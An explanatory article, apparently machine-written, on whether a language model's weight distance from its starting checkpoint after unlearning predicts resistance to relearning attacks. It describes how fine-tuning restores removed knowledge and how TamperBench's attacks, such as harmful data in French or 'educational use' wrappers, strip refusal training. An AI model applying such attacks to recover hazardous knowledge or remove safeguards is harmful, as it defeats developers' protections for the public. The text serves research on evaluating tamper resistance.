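# Parameter distance from initialisation: how far fine-tuning moves a model, and whether that predicts robustness

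## Fine-tuning, removed behaviour and the meanings of robustness

Parameter distance is the size of the difference between a neural network's weights before and after a round of training. It is a single number that anyone with both sets of weights can compute quickly. People who try to remove dangerous knowledge or private data from language models care about it because Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that image classifiers which had moved further from their old weights regained less of what training had removed. Others have since disputed how widely that result applies, and so whether measuring the distance can replace actually trying to restore the behaviour.

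A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, has about a billion of them. Listing all the weights in a single row gives a vector, which is a point in a space with about a billion dimensions, and training moves this point.

Pretraining begins from random weights. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Each adjustment is a step, the learning rate scales its size, and a full pass through the data is an epoch. After very many steps, the model can write, answer questions and recite some of its training text. Fine-tuning continues this process with far less data and a narrower aim, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests. Each round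 of fine-tuning starts from a set of weights called the starting checkpoint. In discussions of parameter distance, "initialisation" usually means this checkpoint, not the random weights from before pretraining.

### Removing behaviour by training

Unlearning is training or editing meant to make a model lose something it has already learned. Developers use it mostly for legal and ethical reasons, to remove copyrighted text, personal data or harmful content. The developer picks a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*). Its utility is its performance on everything it should still be able to do.

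One family of methods raises the model's error on the forget set. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update, so each step makes the correct answer less probable. GradDiff also trains normally on the retain set to limit damage to the model's other abilities. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget-set answers as rejected answers and makes smaller updates once the model is unlikely to give them.

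Other methods work on the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity between input and output. RMU scrambles these patterns on forget data and keeps them steady on retain data. Circuit breakers push them away from the patterns that the original model produced. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero without training, preferably weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dense updates, which change nearly all weights slightly, from selective updates, which change a chosen few a lot. Pruning is selective, and the training-based methods are mostly dense.

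Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appear repeatedly. TOFU consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A model first learns all of them, and the usual task is then to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

### The relearning attack

A relearning attack restores the removed behaviour by fine-tuning an unlearned model further. The attacker needs either the weights, which anyone can download if the developer publishes them, or access to a commercial fine-tuning service. Researchers use the same procedure as a test. Recovery is the amount of behaviour that returns after a stated amount of training. Tamper resistance is how well a removal survives such changes to the model by someone who holds the weights.

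*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of fine-tuning restoring removed knowledge. The researchers used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When given the first title and asked for another, the original model had answered "Le Petit Sultan", but the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on question-and-answer pairs that mention only "Promise by the Seine", it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. The new data did not contain that title, so the weights must still have held it after unlearning.

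Across their tests of this kind, the attack recovered the missing keyword more than 70 per cent of the time when the unlearning had been shallow, and less often when it had lasted longer. Hu and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress a model's outputs but leave the knowledge in place. This would explain why removal can look complete and still be reversed so quickly. Most unlearning procedures check the model's outputs, and a small change that blocks an answer passes that check just as easily as a large change that destroys the stored association. Later training can also easily remove a small block by accident.

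Later training can restore unlearned knowledge even when it concerns a different subject. Yoon and colleagues repeated an earlier benchmark's experiments with equal numbers of training steps, and found that "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored unlearned Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did. They attributed this to shared sentence structure. On TOFU, training on questions with the same wording about different authors restored names that training on questions about the forgotten authors did not.

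Training directly on the removed item restores it even faster. In a small controlled test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret edited out of a model returned after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the network the researchers had edited. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, still scored perfectly on the edited model. The step count is weaker evidence than the probe that the secret survived the edit, because training on a secret can also teach it from scratch.

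Some removed knowledge is harder to recover. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the researchers unlearned facts in five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. It correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 steps of retraining, and 9 after 1,000. The model recovered some knowledge, but far less than Hu and colleagues saw. Resistance therefore varies between unlearned models, and a predictor might account for that variation.

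### The retrained model as reference

Any model will learn something from an attack that trains it on part of the forget set. To distinguish returning knowledge from new knowledge, researchers compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, which has nothing to relearn. Siddiqui and colleagues define an unlearned model as tamper resistant if its accuracy on the forget set after an attack is no higher than the retrained model's after the same attack.

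Retraining is also the perfect unlearning method, but it is impractical because a developer would have to train the model again for every deletion request. In experiments, researchers can retrain small image classifiers. They can also do it for TOFU, where the authors are fictitious, so only the short fine-tuning stage needs repeating. For WMDP, a true reference would require repeating pretraining on filtered text.

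Whether an unlearned model looks robust can depend on whether its score after an attack is compared with its own earlier score or with the score of a model retrained without the forgotten data. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) covers eight unlearning methods on TOFU, each attacked with half of the forgotten authors and tested on the other half. Its main measure is extraction strength, which is near 1 when the model can complete an answer from almost no prompting and near 0 when it cannot. The attack raised the retrained model's score from 0.060 to 0.070 and the RMU model's from 0.029 to 0.195, a clear failure for RMU. The model unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had forgotten rather little before the attack, and afterwards its score was the furthest of the eight from the retrained model's. But its score fell from 0.301 to 0.253, so it would rank as the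 most resistant of the eight if judged only by the change.

A model can also look resistant because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested eleven versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a relearning attack on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, because they could no longer do much at all. A recovery figure is therefore almost useless without a utility figure.

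### Three things "robust" can mean

Papers on parameter distance use "robust" for at least three properties, and a result about one of them does not automatically transfer.

Unlearning is robust if the removed behaviour stays removed when the model is trained further. Most of the dispute about parameter distance concerns this property, and "robustness" without a qualifier refers to it below.

Robustness can also mean that a model's old skills survive new training. The opposite is catastrophic forgetting. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, fell from about 0.4 to about 0.08 after fine-tuning on a mixture of instruction data. The model had started repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. Unlearning fails if the model retains what it was meant to lose, so the same large move in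 weight space might be good for unlearning but bad for preserving skills.

Finally, robustness can mean that a model still performs well on unfamiliar inputs, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to label sketches. This sense doesn't involve a second round of training or an attacker.

### Why people want a score that needs no attack

The obvious way to test whether removed behaviour will come back is to try to bring it back, but this is slow. Chen and colleagues report that their shortest relearning attack takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics card for a model with 1 billion weights and over an hour for one with 14 billion, and each run tests only one version of the model. They also compute a score from the weights and a little sample data, which takes between 25 seconds and about 4 minutes. This would save a developer a lot of time when choosing among hundreds of candidate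 settings.

The larger trouble is that the answer depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues varied the settings against the same unlearned TOFU models, training on forget and retain data together. These are the extraction strengths they measured (lower means less recovery):

| Attack | Retrained model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 1 epoch, learning rate 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
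| 1 epoch, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 1 epoch, learning rate 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 |
| 1 epoch, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 5 epochs, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| 10 epochs, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks better than NPO, and even than the retrained model. At double that rate, RMU recovers more than three times as much as NPO. At the highest rate the two are level, but only because the attack has reduced every model's utility by nearly a quarter. The choice of data matters as much as the learning rate. With retain data alone or forget data alone, at a learning rate of 0.00001, the RMU model stays below 0.04. With ten epochs, even the retrained model climbs to 0.365, because it learns the answers from the attack data.

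More training does not reliably recover more of the removed behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that their TOFU attack became less successful after about 40 steps, and Yoon and colleagues found that recovery often peaks partway through a run, so a tester who measures only at the end can miss the peak.

TamperBench provides the most systematic evidence on how much the choice of attack matters. Hossain and colleagues built it as a common test of whether safety training survives tampering, and ran nine attacks on 21 models with published weights. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. They graded compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and all 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most harmful attack.

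The individual attacks differ a good deal despite that uniform result. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary book text, with no harmful examples, brought it to an average of 0.35, while malicious attacks brought it to 0.85. Across models, the averages for the malicious fine-tuning attacks ranged from 0.76 for harmful data in French to 0.84 for training that wraps each harmful answer in an "educational use" disclaimer.

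Attack strength can also determine whether a defence appears to work. Against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with 2 per cent harmful data, a tuned version of the defence Booster held Qwen3-8B to 0.07, while the undefended model reached 0.56. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in that comparison reached at least 0.82. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers put the limit of the best defences at several hundred.

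TamperBench's main experiments test refusal, a behaviour that safety training adds without removing the underlying knowledge, so its results do not measure how well unlearning holds. The TOFU results seem similarly sensitive to settings, though. A score that needs no attack would spare developers the expense of running one and the temptation to choose a weak one. However, the only way to validate such a score is to compare it with the recovery measured after an attack, which someone still has to choose.

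## How parameter distance is computed

To compute parameter distance, take two checkpoints of the same network, subtract each weight in one from its counterpart in the other, and combine the differences into a single number. This requires no data, and nobody has to run the model. Most work on unlearning uses the Euclidean norm, also called L2. If $\theta_0$ is the vector of starting weights, $\theta_1$ the vector after training, and $\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ the change, then

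$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

If a model had three weights and they moved by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the distance would be 0.5. Squaring the changes gives large ones disproportionate influence, so one weight that moves by 0.1 adds as much to the sum as 10,000 weights that each move by 0.001.

### Other ways to measure the same change

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, several to a layer. The Frobenius norm of a matrix's change is the L2 distance calculated over that matrix alone, and the squares of these norms add up to the square of the total distance. Researchers can therefore split a distance by layer to see where the change happened. For example, when Chen and colleagues ran the unlearning method RMU on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, they trained one matrix in each of three layers, and the model moved a distance of 26.3. That is a typical (root-mean-square) change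 of about 0.0002 per weight across the whole network and about 0.0018, roughly eight times as much, within the three trained matrices.

Relative distance divides the norm of the change by the norm of the starting weights, $\|\Delta\|_2 / \|\theta_0\|_2$. A change of norm 5 is a relative distance of 25 per cent in a layer whose starting weights have norm 20, but only 1 per cent if they have norm 500. Computing relative distance for each layer shows large proportional changes in small layers, which the total can hide.

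The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes without squaring them, so many small changes have more influence on the total. The share of weights changed is the fraction of weights that differ, regardless of the size of the difference. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of changes can stretch an input vector, so it is large when the change acts strongly on a particular input direction.

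These measures can disagree completely about changes of equal L2 size. The table below gives three invented changes to a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns:

| Change | L2 | L1 | Spectral norm | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight moves by 0.001, with random signs | 1 | 1,000 | about 0.06 | 100% |
| 100 weights in a single row move by 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 weights, no two in the same row or column, move by 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

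A related quantity compares a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches inputs along its main directions, before and after training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this as one of their measures in *The Path Not Taken*. This quantity is never larger than the Frobenius distance and can be much smaller, because rotating a matrix changes its entries but not its singular values. They therefore measured the rotation of the main directions separately.

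None of these measures takes into account what a weight does. Fisher-weighted L2 tries to do so by giving more influence to changes that affect the model's output probabilities:

$$\|\Delta\|_F = \sqrt{\Delta^\top F \Delta}$$

The subscript refers to $F$, the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small move in each direction of weight space. Computing it requires sample inputs, and the result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tests whether weight changes predict the loss of old skills, so it uses inputs from the old task. The full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal.

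For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new models is approximately half the squared Fisher-weighted distance. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's. Zhu and colleagues use this relation to work out how far the weights can move in one training step that changes the outputs by at most $K$:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \lesssim \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

The number $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity in any direction that the step uses. If $K$ is 0.01 and $\mu$ is 1, the weights can move by at most about 0.14. If $\mu$ is 0.0001, they can move by up to about 14 under the same limit on output change. Plain distance is therefore a poor guide to the change in behaviour when the model has insensitive directions. In the extreme case, the weights can move without affecting the outputs.

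### Distance for a low-rank adapter

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA) because training every weight takes a lot of memory. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, whose product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$. The rank $r$ is small; Zhu and colleagues tried 8, 32 and 64. The adapted model uses $W_0 + cBA$, where $c$ is a fixed scaling factor, so the change from $W_0$ is $cBA$.

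One way to get the distance is to multiply out $BA$ and square every entry, but there is a shortcut. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix $M$ equals the trace of $M^\top M$, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace the same. Therefore

$$\|cBA\|_F^2 = c^2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^\top B^\top B A) = c^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big((B^\top B)(A A^\top)\big)$$

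Both $B^\top B$ and $AA^\top$ are $r$ by $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, the calculation needs two 16 by 16 matrices, while $BA$ has nearly 17 million entries. The model's distance is the square root of the sum of the results for all the adapted matrices.

Measuring the adapter's own weights instead of the change they make to the model is an easy mistake. Standard LoRA starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model has not moved, even though $A$ has a sizeable norm. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ also changes their norms without changing the model.

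In some variants, the adapter's product is not zero at the start, so its starting value must be subtracted. PiSSA, for example, starts its adapter with the strongest components of $W_0$ and removes them from the frozen matrix, so the product is already large before training. If the adapter starts at $B_0A_0$, the change is $c(BA - B_0A_0)$. The same trace formula works after placing $B$ and $-B_0$ side by side and stacking $A$ on top of $A_0$, which doubles the rank.

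### Why distances do not compare across model sizes

Suppose someone adds independent random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to each of $d$ weights. The squared change in each weight averages $s^2$, so the sum is about $ds^2$, and the distance is about

$$s\sqrt{d}$$

With billions of weights, the result barely varies from one random draw to another.

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers. Each layer has an MLP, which transforms the activity at each word position separately and contains three matrices of 5,120 by 13,824 weights. This gives about 10.2 billion MLP weights in total, and the square root of that number is about 101,000. With $s = 0.002$, the formula gives a distance of 202. Chen and colleagues added this noise as a control and report a distance of 201.9. Doubling the noise doubles the distance to 403.8. Adding noise with $s = 0.002$ to the 805 million MLP weights of Llama-3.2-1B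 would give a distance of only about 57, although the typical weight would move by the same amount.

Model size has a similar effect on the distance produced by deliberate edits. Chen and colleagues pruned 3 per cent of the MLP weights in Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The larger model has about 2.6 times as many MLP weights, so its distance should be about 1.6 times as large if its weights are of similar magnitude. Scaling up the smaller model's distance of 111.3 gives 180, and the measured distance was 182.3, so model size accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two models' distances.

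Raw distances therefore cannot be compared across model sizes, and a threshold set for one model does not apply to another. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the root-mean-square change per weight, which removes the effect of the number of weights. Relative distance also accounts for differences in weight scale between models. Both corrections are incomplete because they average over all weights, including those the update did not change.

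The kind of update affects L2 distance even more than the size of the model does. Chen and colleagues tested methods for making Llama-3.2-1B forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. The four training-based methods moved the weights by between 0.8 and 1.3, while two pruning methods moved them by 111 and 120. Pruning produced larger distances because it changed each affected weight far more. The 3 per cent pruning set about 24 million weights to zero, and its distance of 111 means that these weights had a typical size of about 0.023. NPO's distance of 1.07, spread over the whole model, comes to a typical change of about 0.00003 per weight. Ranking a mix of pruned and trained models by L2 distance will therefore mostly separate the two types.

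### Displacement and path length

Parameter distance is a net displacement. It compares the two ends of training and ignores the route between them. Path length adds up the individual steps:

$$\sum_t \|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\|_2$$

Net displacement can equal the path length, which is the sum of the step lengths, but never exceed it. Ten thousand steps of length 0.01 have a path length of 100. The displacement is also 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 1 if their directions are random, because the displacement then grows with the square root of the number of steps.

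Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found some of this cancellation in a run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. Reinforcement learning has a model produce its own answers and then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. About 20 per cent of the weights finished the run with values different from their starting ones. Another 8 per cent received updates that cancelled out, which added to the path but not to the displacement. The researchers counted the remaining 72 per cent as never updated, although that count depends on numerical precision, as explained below.

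Displacement also depends on when training stops, because weights can keep moving after the model has fitted its training data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained an image classifier and tracked its path norm, which combines the weights along every route from the network's input to its output. With the optimiser Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the classifier fitted all its training examples by about epoch 114, yet the path norm kept rising. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm drifted slowly down instead. Test error was similar in both cases. The path norm is not a distance from a checkpoint, but its drift shows that the weights were still changing. Two runs that reach the same accuracy can therefore end at different distances from their starting checkpoint for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned or lost.

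For most published models, outsiders can compute only the displacement, because the developer releases the final weights without the intermediate ones. This is a limitation for questions about unlearning, because displacement can't distinguish a long training run that moves away and then back towards its start from a short one that stays close to it.

### Which weights count

The distance between two checkpoints depends on which weights are included. Chen and colleagues propose a score as an alternative to distance, and for it they compare only the seven large matrices in each layer of a Llama or Qwen model: four in attention, which moves information between word positions, and three in the MLP. This leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each word fragment into a vector. The embeddings make up about a fifth of all weights in Llama-3.2-1B. Including them can raise the L2 distance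 but never lower it, and will lower the average change per weight if training barely changed them. Llama-3.2-1B also uses this table to produce its output, so software that lists the table under two names can count its change twice.

Normalisation layers, which rescale activity inside the network, cause a different problem. In language models, these layers have a few trained weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly changed these weights, so leaving them out of such a comparison makes little difference. ResNet image classifiers, which Siddiqui and colleagues used, also keep running averages of the activity. A saved checkpoint contains these averages alongside the weights, but the optimiser does not train them. Subtracting every number in one checkpoint from the matching number in the other includes the averages in the distance, and they may be much larger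 than the weights. Running the model on new data in training mode can change the averages without any update to the weights.

These choices matter when someone compares distances from different papers, but not much when a researcher applies the same rule to every model in a comparison. Readers can't check whether distances from two papers are comparable unless both papers list which weights they included.

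### Numerical precision

Most large language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases a change of less than about 0.00006. According to Zhu and colleagues, the smallest change that registers is between 0.195 and 0.391 per cent of the weight, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two.

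Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 in their reinforcement learning runs. Adam-family optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight near 0.02 would need about 60 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. Training software commonly keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between values, where these small steps accumulate. The model itself runs on a copy rounded to bfloat16. Without the master copy, rounding would erase each step and the weight would never move.

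Rounding also affects L2 distance. Converting a billion float32 weights with a typical size of 0.02 to bfloat16 introduces a rounding error of about 0.15 per cent, which comes to a distance of nearly 1. The training-based unlearning methods above moved a model of about this size by 0.8 to 1.3. Comparing a float32 checkpoint with a bfloat16 one could therefore give a distance as large as that of a whole unlearning run, even without any training. The error is negligible for pruned models, whose distances are above 100.

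### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Numerical precision is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after this training, across seven algorithms and ten models, and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on supplied answers, only 6 to 15 per cent were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The changes were sparse but, unlike a LoRA update, not low-rank. In four models, their average rank was above 99 per cent of the maximum.

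Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. After a full run, they trained again from the same start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, 90.5 per cent of the weights in the two resulting models matched to within 0.00001, and with another method, DPO, 94 per cent did. With both methods, all the weights matched to within 0.0001. The restricted models did as well as or slightly better than the full ones on the test questions. The researchers took this as evidence that reinforcement learning works through a small subnetwork.

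Shenfeld and colleagues, who were looking for predictors of forgetting, instead attribute the sparsity to bfloat16, which they think was too coarse to record the missing updates. When they repeated their training in float32, the models performed identically and the sparsity vanished. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a paper on copying weights between machines during training, reports the same contrast within a single run. After an update to a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, fewer than 1 per cent of the bfloat16 weights had changed, compared with 99.46 per cent of the float32 master weights. These figures are for individual updates, so they are not directly comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' totals for whole training runs.

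Mukherjee and colleagues' counting rule added a further distortion because it treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever the size of the weights. Zhu and colleagues point out that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a jump of about 134 bfloat16 steps, and still count as unchanged. Their own rule counts a weight as changed only if the difference exceeds a thousandth of the larger value, which in bfloat16 amounts to checking whether the stored numbers differ at all. By this better measure, 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, though some recent models are far less sparse than the earlier figures suggested.

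The same rounding applies to both kinds of training, so it cannot alone explain why they differ. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to learning rates. Reinforcement learning tends to become unstable at high learning rates (above about 0.000005 in that paper's tests), so people use lower rates than for supervised fine-tuning, and more of the updates fall below the rounding threshold. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

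Mukherjee and colleagues instead stress the training data. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged in one test, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The data may well be part of the explanation, because answers to which a model already assigns high probability require smaller adjustments. But several of these figures come from public models that other groups had trained, possibly with different learning rates.

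Zhu and colleagues think that rounding amplifies a real pattern. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between pairs of runs was 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. In another model, they rearranged the weights of two layers without changing its outputs, then trained it again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere, so where the visible changes occur depends on how the starting weights are arranged. This is good evidence for a pattern in where the larger changes occur, but it doesn't support the claim that the other weights receive no updates.

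The precision explanation is correct in that reinforcement learning changes nearly every weight in float32. But the bfloat16 file a developer releases may be mostly identical to the one before. The share of weights changed is therefore sensitive to the number format, the tolerance and the learning rate, and a researcher who reports it should state all three.

### The choice of reference point

A distance also needs a starting point, and a model usually has several earlier versions to measure from. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish the random weights before training, the pretrained classifier, the unlearned classifier, and a classifier retrained from random weights without the forget set. They measure distance from the pretrained classifier, which they treat as the original model because it still has the knowledge that unlearning should remove.

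With language models, the choice of which model to measure from is less obvious, because fine-tuning may have added the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on TOFU's invented authors and then wants to remove everything it learned about them. The developer can do this perfectly by going back to the base model, which was never trained on the authors. The result's distance from the fine-tuned model is however far fine-tuning moved the weights, but its distance from the base model is zero, so measuring from the base model would rank this perfect removal as the least thorough one possible.

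A model's distances from the base model and from the original model differ by at most the distance between those two models. If fine-tuning put them 3 apart, the choice of reference point changes the result by at most 3. That matters little for a pruned model at a distance of 111, but it can change the ranking of a model that unlearning moved by only 1. The choice also matters for defences that work in stages. Siddiqui and colleagues tested TAR, which starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning, so measuring from that checkpoint would leave out the first stage.

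Chen and colleagues also give the distance from the original TOFU model to a model retrained without the forgotten authors. When a tenth of the authors are to be forgotten, this distance is 3.3 for the 1-billion-weight Llama model and 5.3 for the 3-billion-weight one. These distances are small because the original and retrained models both come from a short round of fine-tuning on the same base model. On the smaller model, the training-based unlearning methods moved less than half as far as the retrained model, and the pruning methods moved more than thirty times as far. An image classifier retrained from new random weights has no such starting point in common with the original. How far a model that never learned the forgotten data is from the original therefore depends on where its training began.

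## The theoretical argument that larger displacement makes recovery harder

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that relearning attacks succeed when unlearning has not moved a model far enough from its original weights. The argument starts from Hu and colleagues' conclusion that current methods suppress a behaviour without deleting the knowledge behind it. If the weights have barely moved, most of the network is unchanged, including whatever produced the behaviour. Further training then only has to undo a small adjustment, which is much quicker than learning the behaviour from scratch.

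Jain and colleagues (2023) similarly describe fine-tuning in general as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact underneath, so a little relevant training can revive them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote this passage at the start of *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on keeping dangerous material out of pretraining.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by comparing models with the same outputs but different training histories. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an identical model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. They did the same with a third model that started from random weights. All three now behaved alike on both languages.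 But when they trained each model on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other two. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

This is good evidence that a model can keep the mechanism for a behaviour it no longer shows. It is weaker evidence about the effect of distance, because a random start changes both what the weights contain and how far they are from the bilingual model, and the experiment can't separate the two.

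Deleting information does not guarantee slow recovery either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a final layer that gives the same output for every input, so its outputs contain no information about the correct answers. The layer still responds to training exactly as it did before, and in one version a single gradient step restores the behaviour. A proponent could reply that the machinery is the features feeding into this layer, which are intact. But then "deletion" has to mean damaging whatever makes the behaviour quick to learn, which is much harder than removing the information.

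### A minimum number of steps

Distance enters the argument through the length of a training step. In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts $h$ times the gradient from the weights. Here $h$ is the step size, or learning rate, and the gradient is the vector of slopes that shows how the error changes with each weight. If the gradient's norm never exceeds $G$, one step moves the model by at most $hG$, and $T$ steps move it by at most $ThG$. To cover a distance $r$, training therefore needs

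$$T \ge \frac{r}{hG}$$

With $h = 0.01$ and $G = 5$, a step covers at most 0.05, so a distance of 10 takes at least 200 steps. Doubling the distance doubles this minimum.

For real unlearned models, the minimum number of steps can be very small. Adam-family optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate $h$, whatever the size of the gradient, so with $d$ weights a step can be about $h\sqrt{d}$ long. With a billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, that length is about 0.3. The unlearning method NPO moved Llama-3.2-1B by only 1.07 on TOFU, a distance an attacker could in principle cover in four steps. Pruning 3 per cent of the MLP weights produced a distance of 111, which would take about 350 steps to cover.

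Actual recovery time need not grow in proportion to distance, because gradients are often larger further from the target. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues analyse a model with a single weight and a squared error, where each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction is a tenth, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.01 takes 44 steps. Shrinking it from 2 to 0.01 takes 51, so doubling the initial distance adds only seven steps.

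Distance also appears in standard results on how quickly training converges. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use one for gradient descent in which the number of steps is

$$\left(\frac{Lr}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

The constant $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, $r$ is the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker is heading for, and $\epsilon$ is how small the gradient must become. Doubling $r$ quadruples the number of steps. But the underlying theorem gives only an upper bound on the steps an attack needs, so a large value doesn't prove that recovery will be slow.

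Rosati, Zeng and colleagues are themselves pessimistic about distance as a defence. They argue that pretrained weights already lie close to good weights for most tasks, and that earlier attempts to increase the distance by gradient ascent have not worked. They prefer to increase $L$, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

### The nearest weights that have the behaviour

The step-count bound is correct, but parameter distance is the wrong number to put into it. An attacker doesn't need to restore the original model. Any weights that produce the behaviour will do. If $S$ is the set of all such weights, $\theta_u$ the unlearned model and $\theta_0$ the original, the distance that matters is

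$$\min_{\theta \in S}\|\theta_u - \theta\|_2 \;\le\; \|\theta_u - \theta_0\|_2$$

The inequality holds because the original model has the behaviour and so belongs to $S$. Parameter distance is therefore only an upper limit on how far an attack has to go. It can't be used to calculate a minimum number of steps, because much closer weights may also have the behaviour.

Consider a model with two weights. The first controls the behaviour, and unlearning moves it by 0.1. The second is unused, and unlearning moves it by 100. The parameter distance is

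$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 100^2} \approx 100$$

A large distance doesn't by itself show that recovery takes many steps. With the same step size and gradient limit as before, moving a distance of 100 would take at least 2,000 steps, but recovery here only requires moving the first weight back by 0.1, which could take as few as two.

Chen and colleagues raise the same objection about real networks, that a random or destructive update can move a model a long way without making it unlearn anything in a useful sense.

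If an unlearned model is at a distance of 1 from the original, then weights with the behaviour exist within 1 of it. This part of the argument is sound, and it gives a reason to distrust methods that barely move the weights. But fine-tuning won't necessarily find those nearby weights. The Llama-3.2-1B model retrained without a tenth of TOFU's authors is only 3.3 from the original, even though it never learned about those authors.

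Chen and colleagues explain one way training can fail to reverse even a small weight change. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the input it multiplies, so the weight does not move if the attacker's data never activates that input. If the input to the first weight in the example above is active only on forgotten material, an attacker who trains on retain data alone will never move that weight back, however short the distance. The protection weakens once the attacker has some of the forget set, because that data activates the input.

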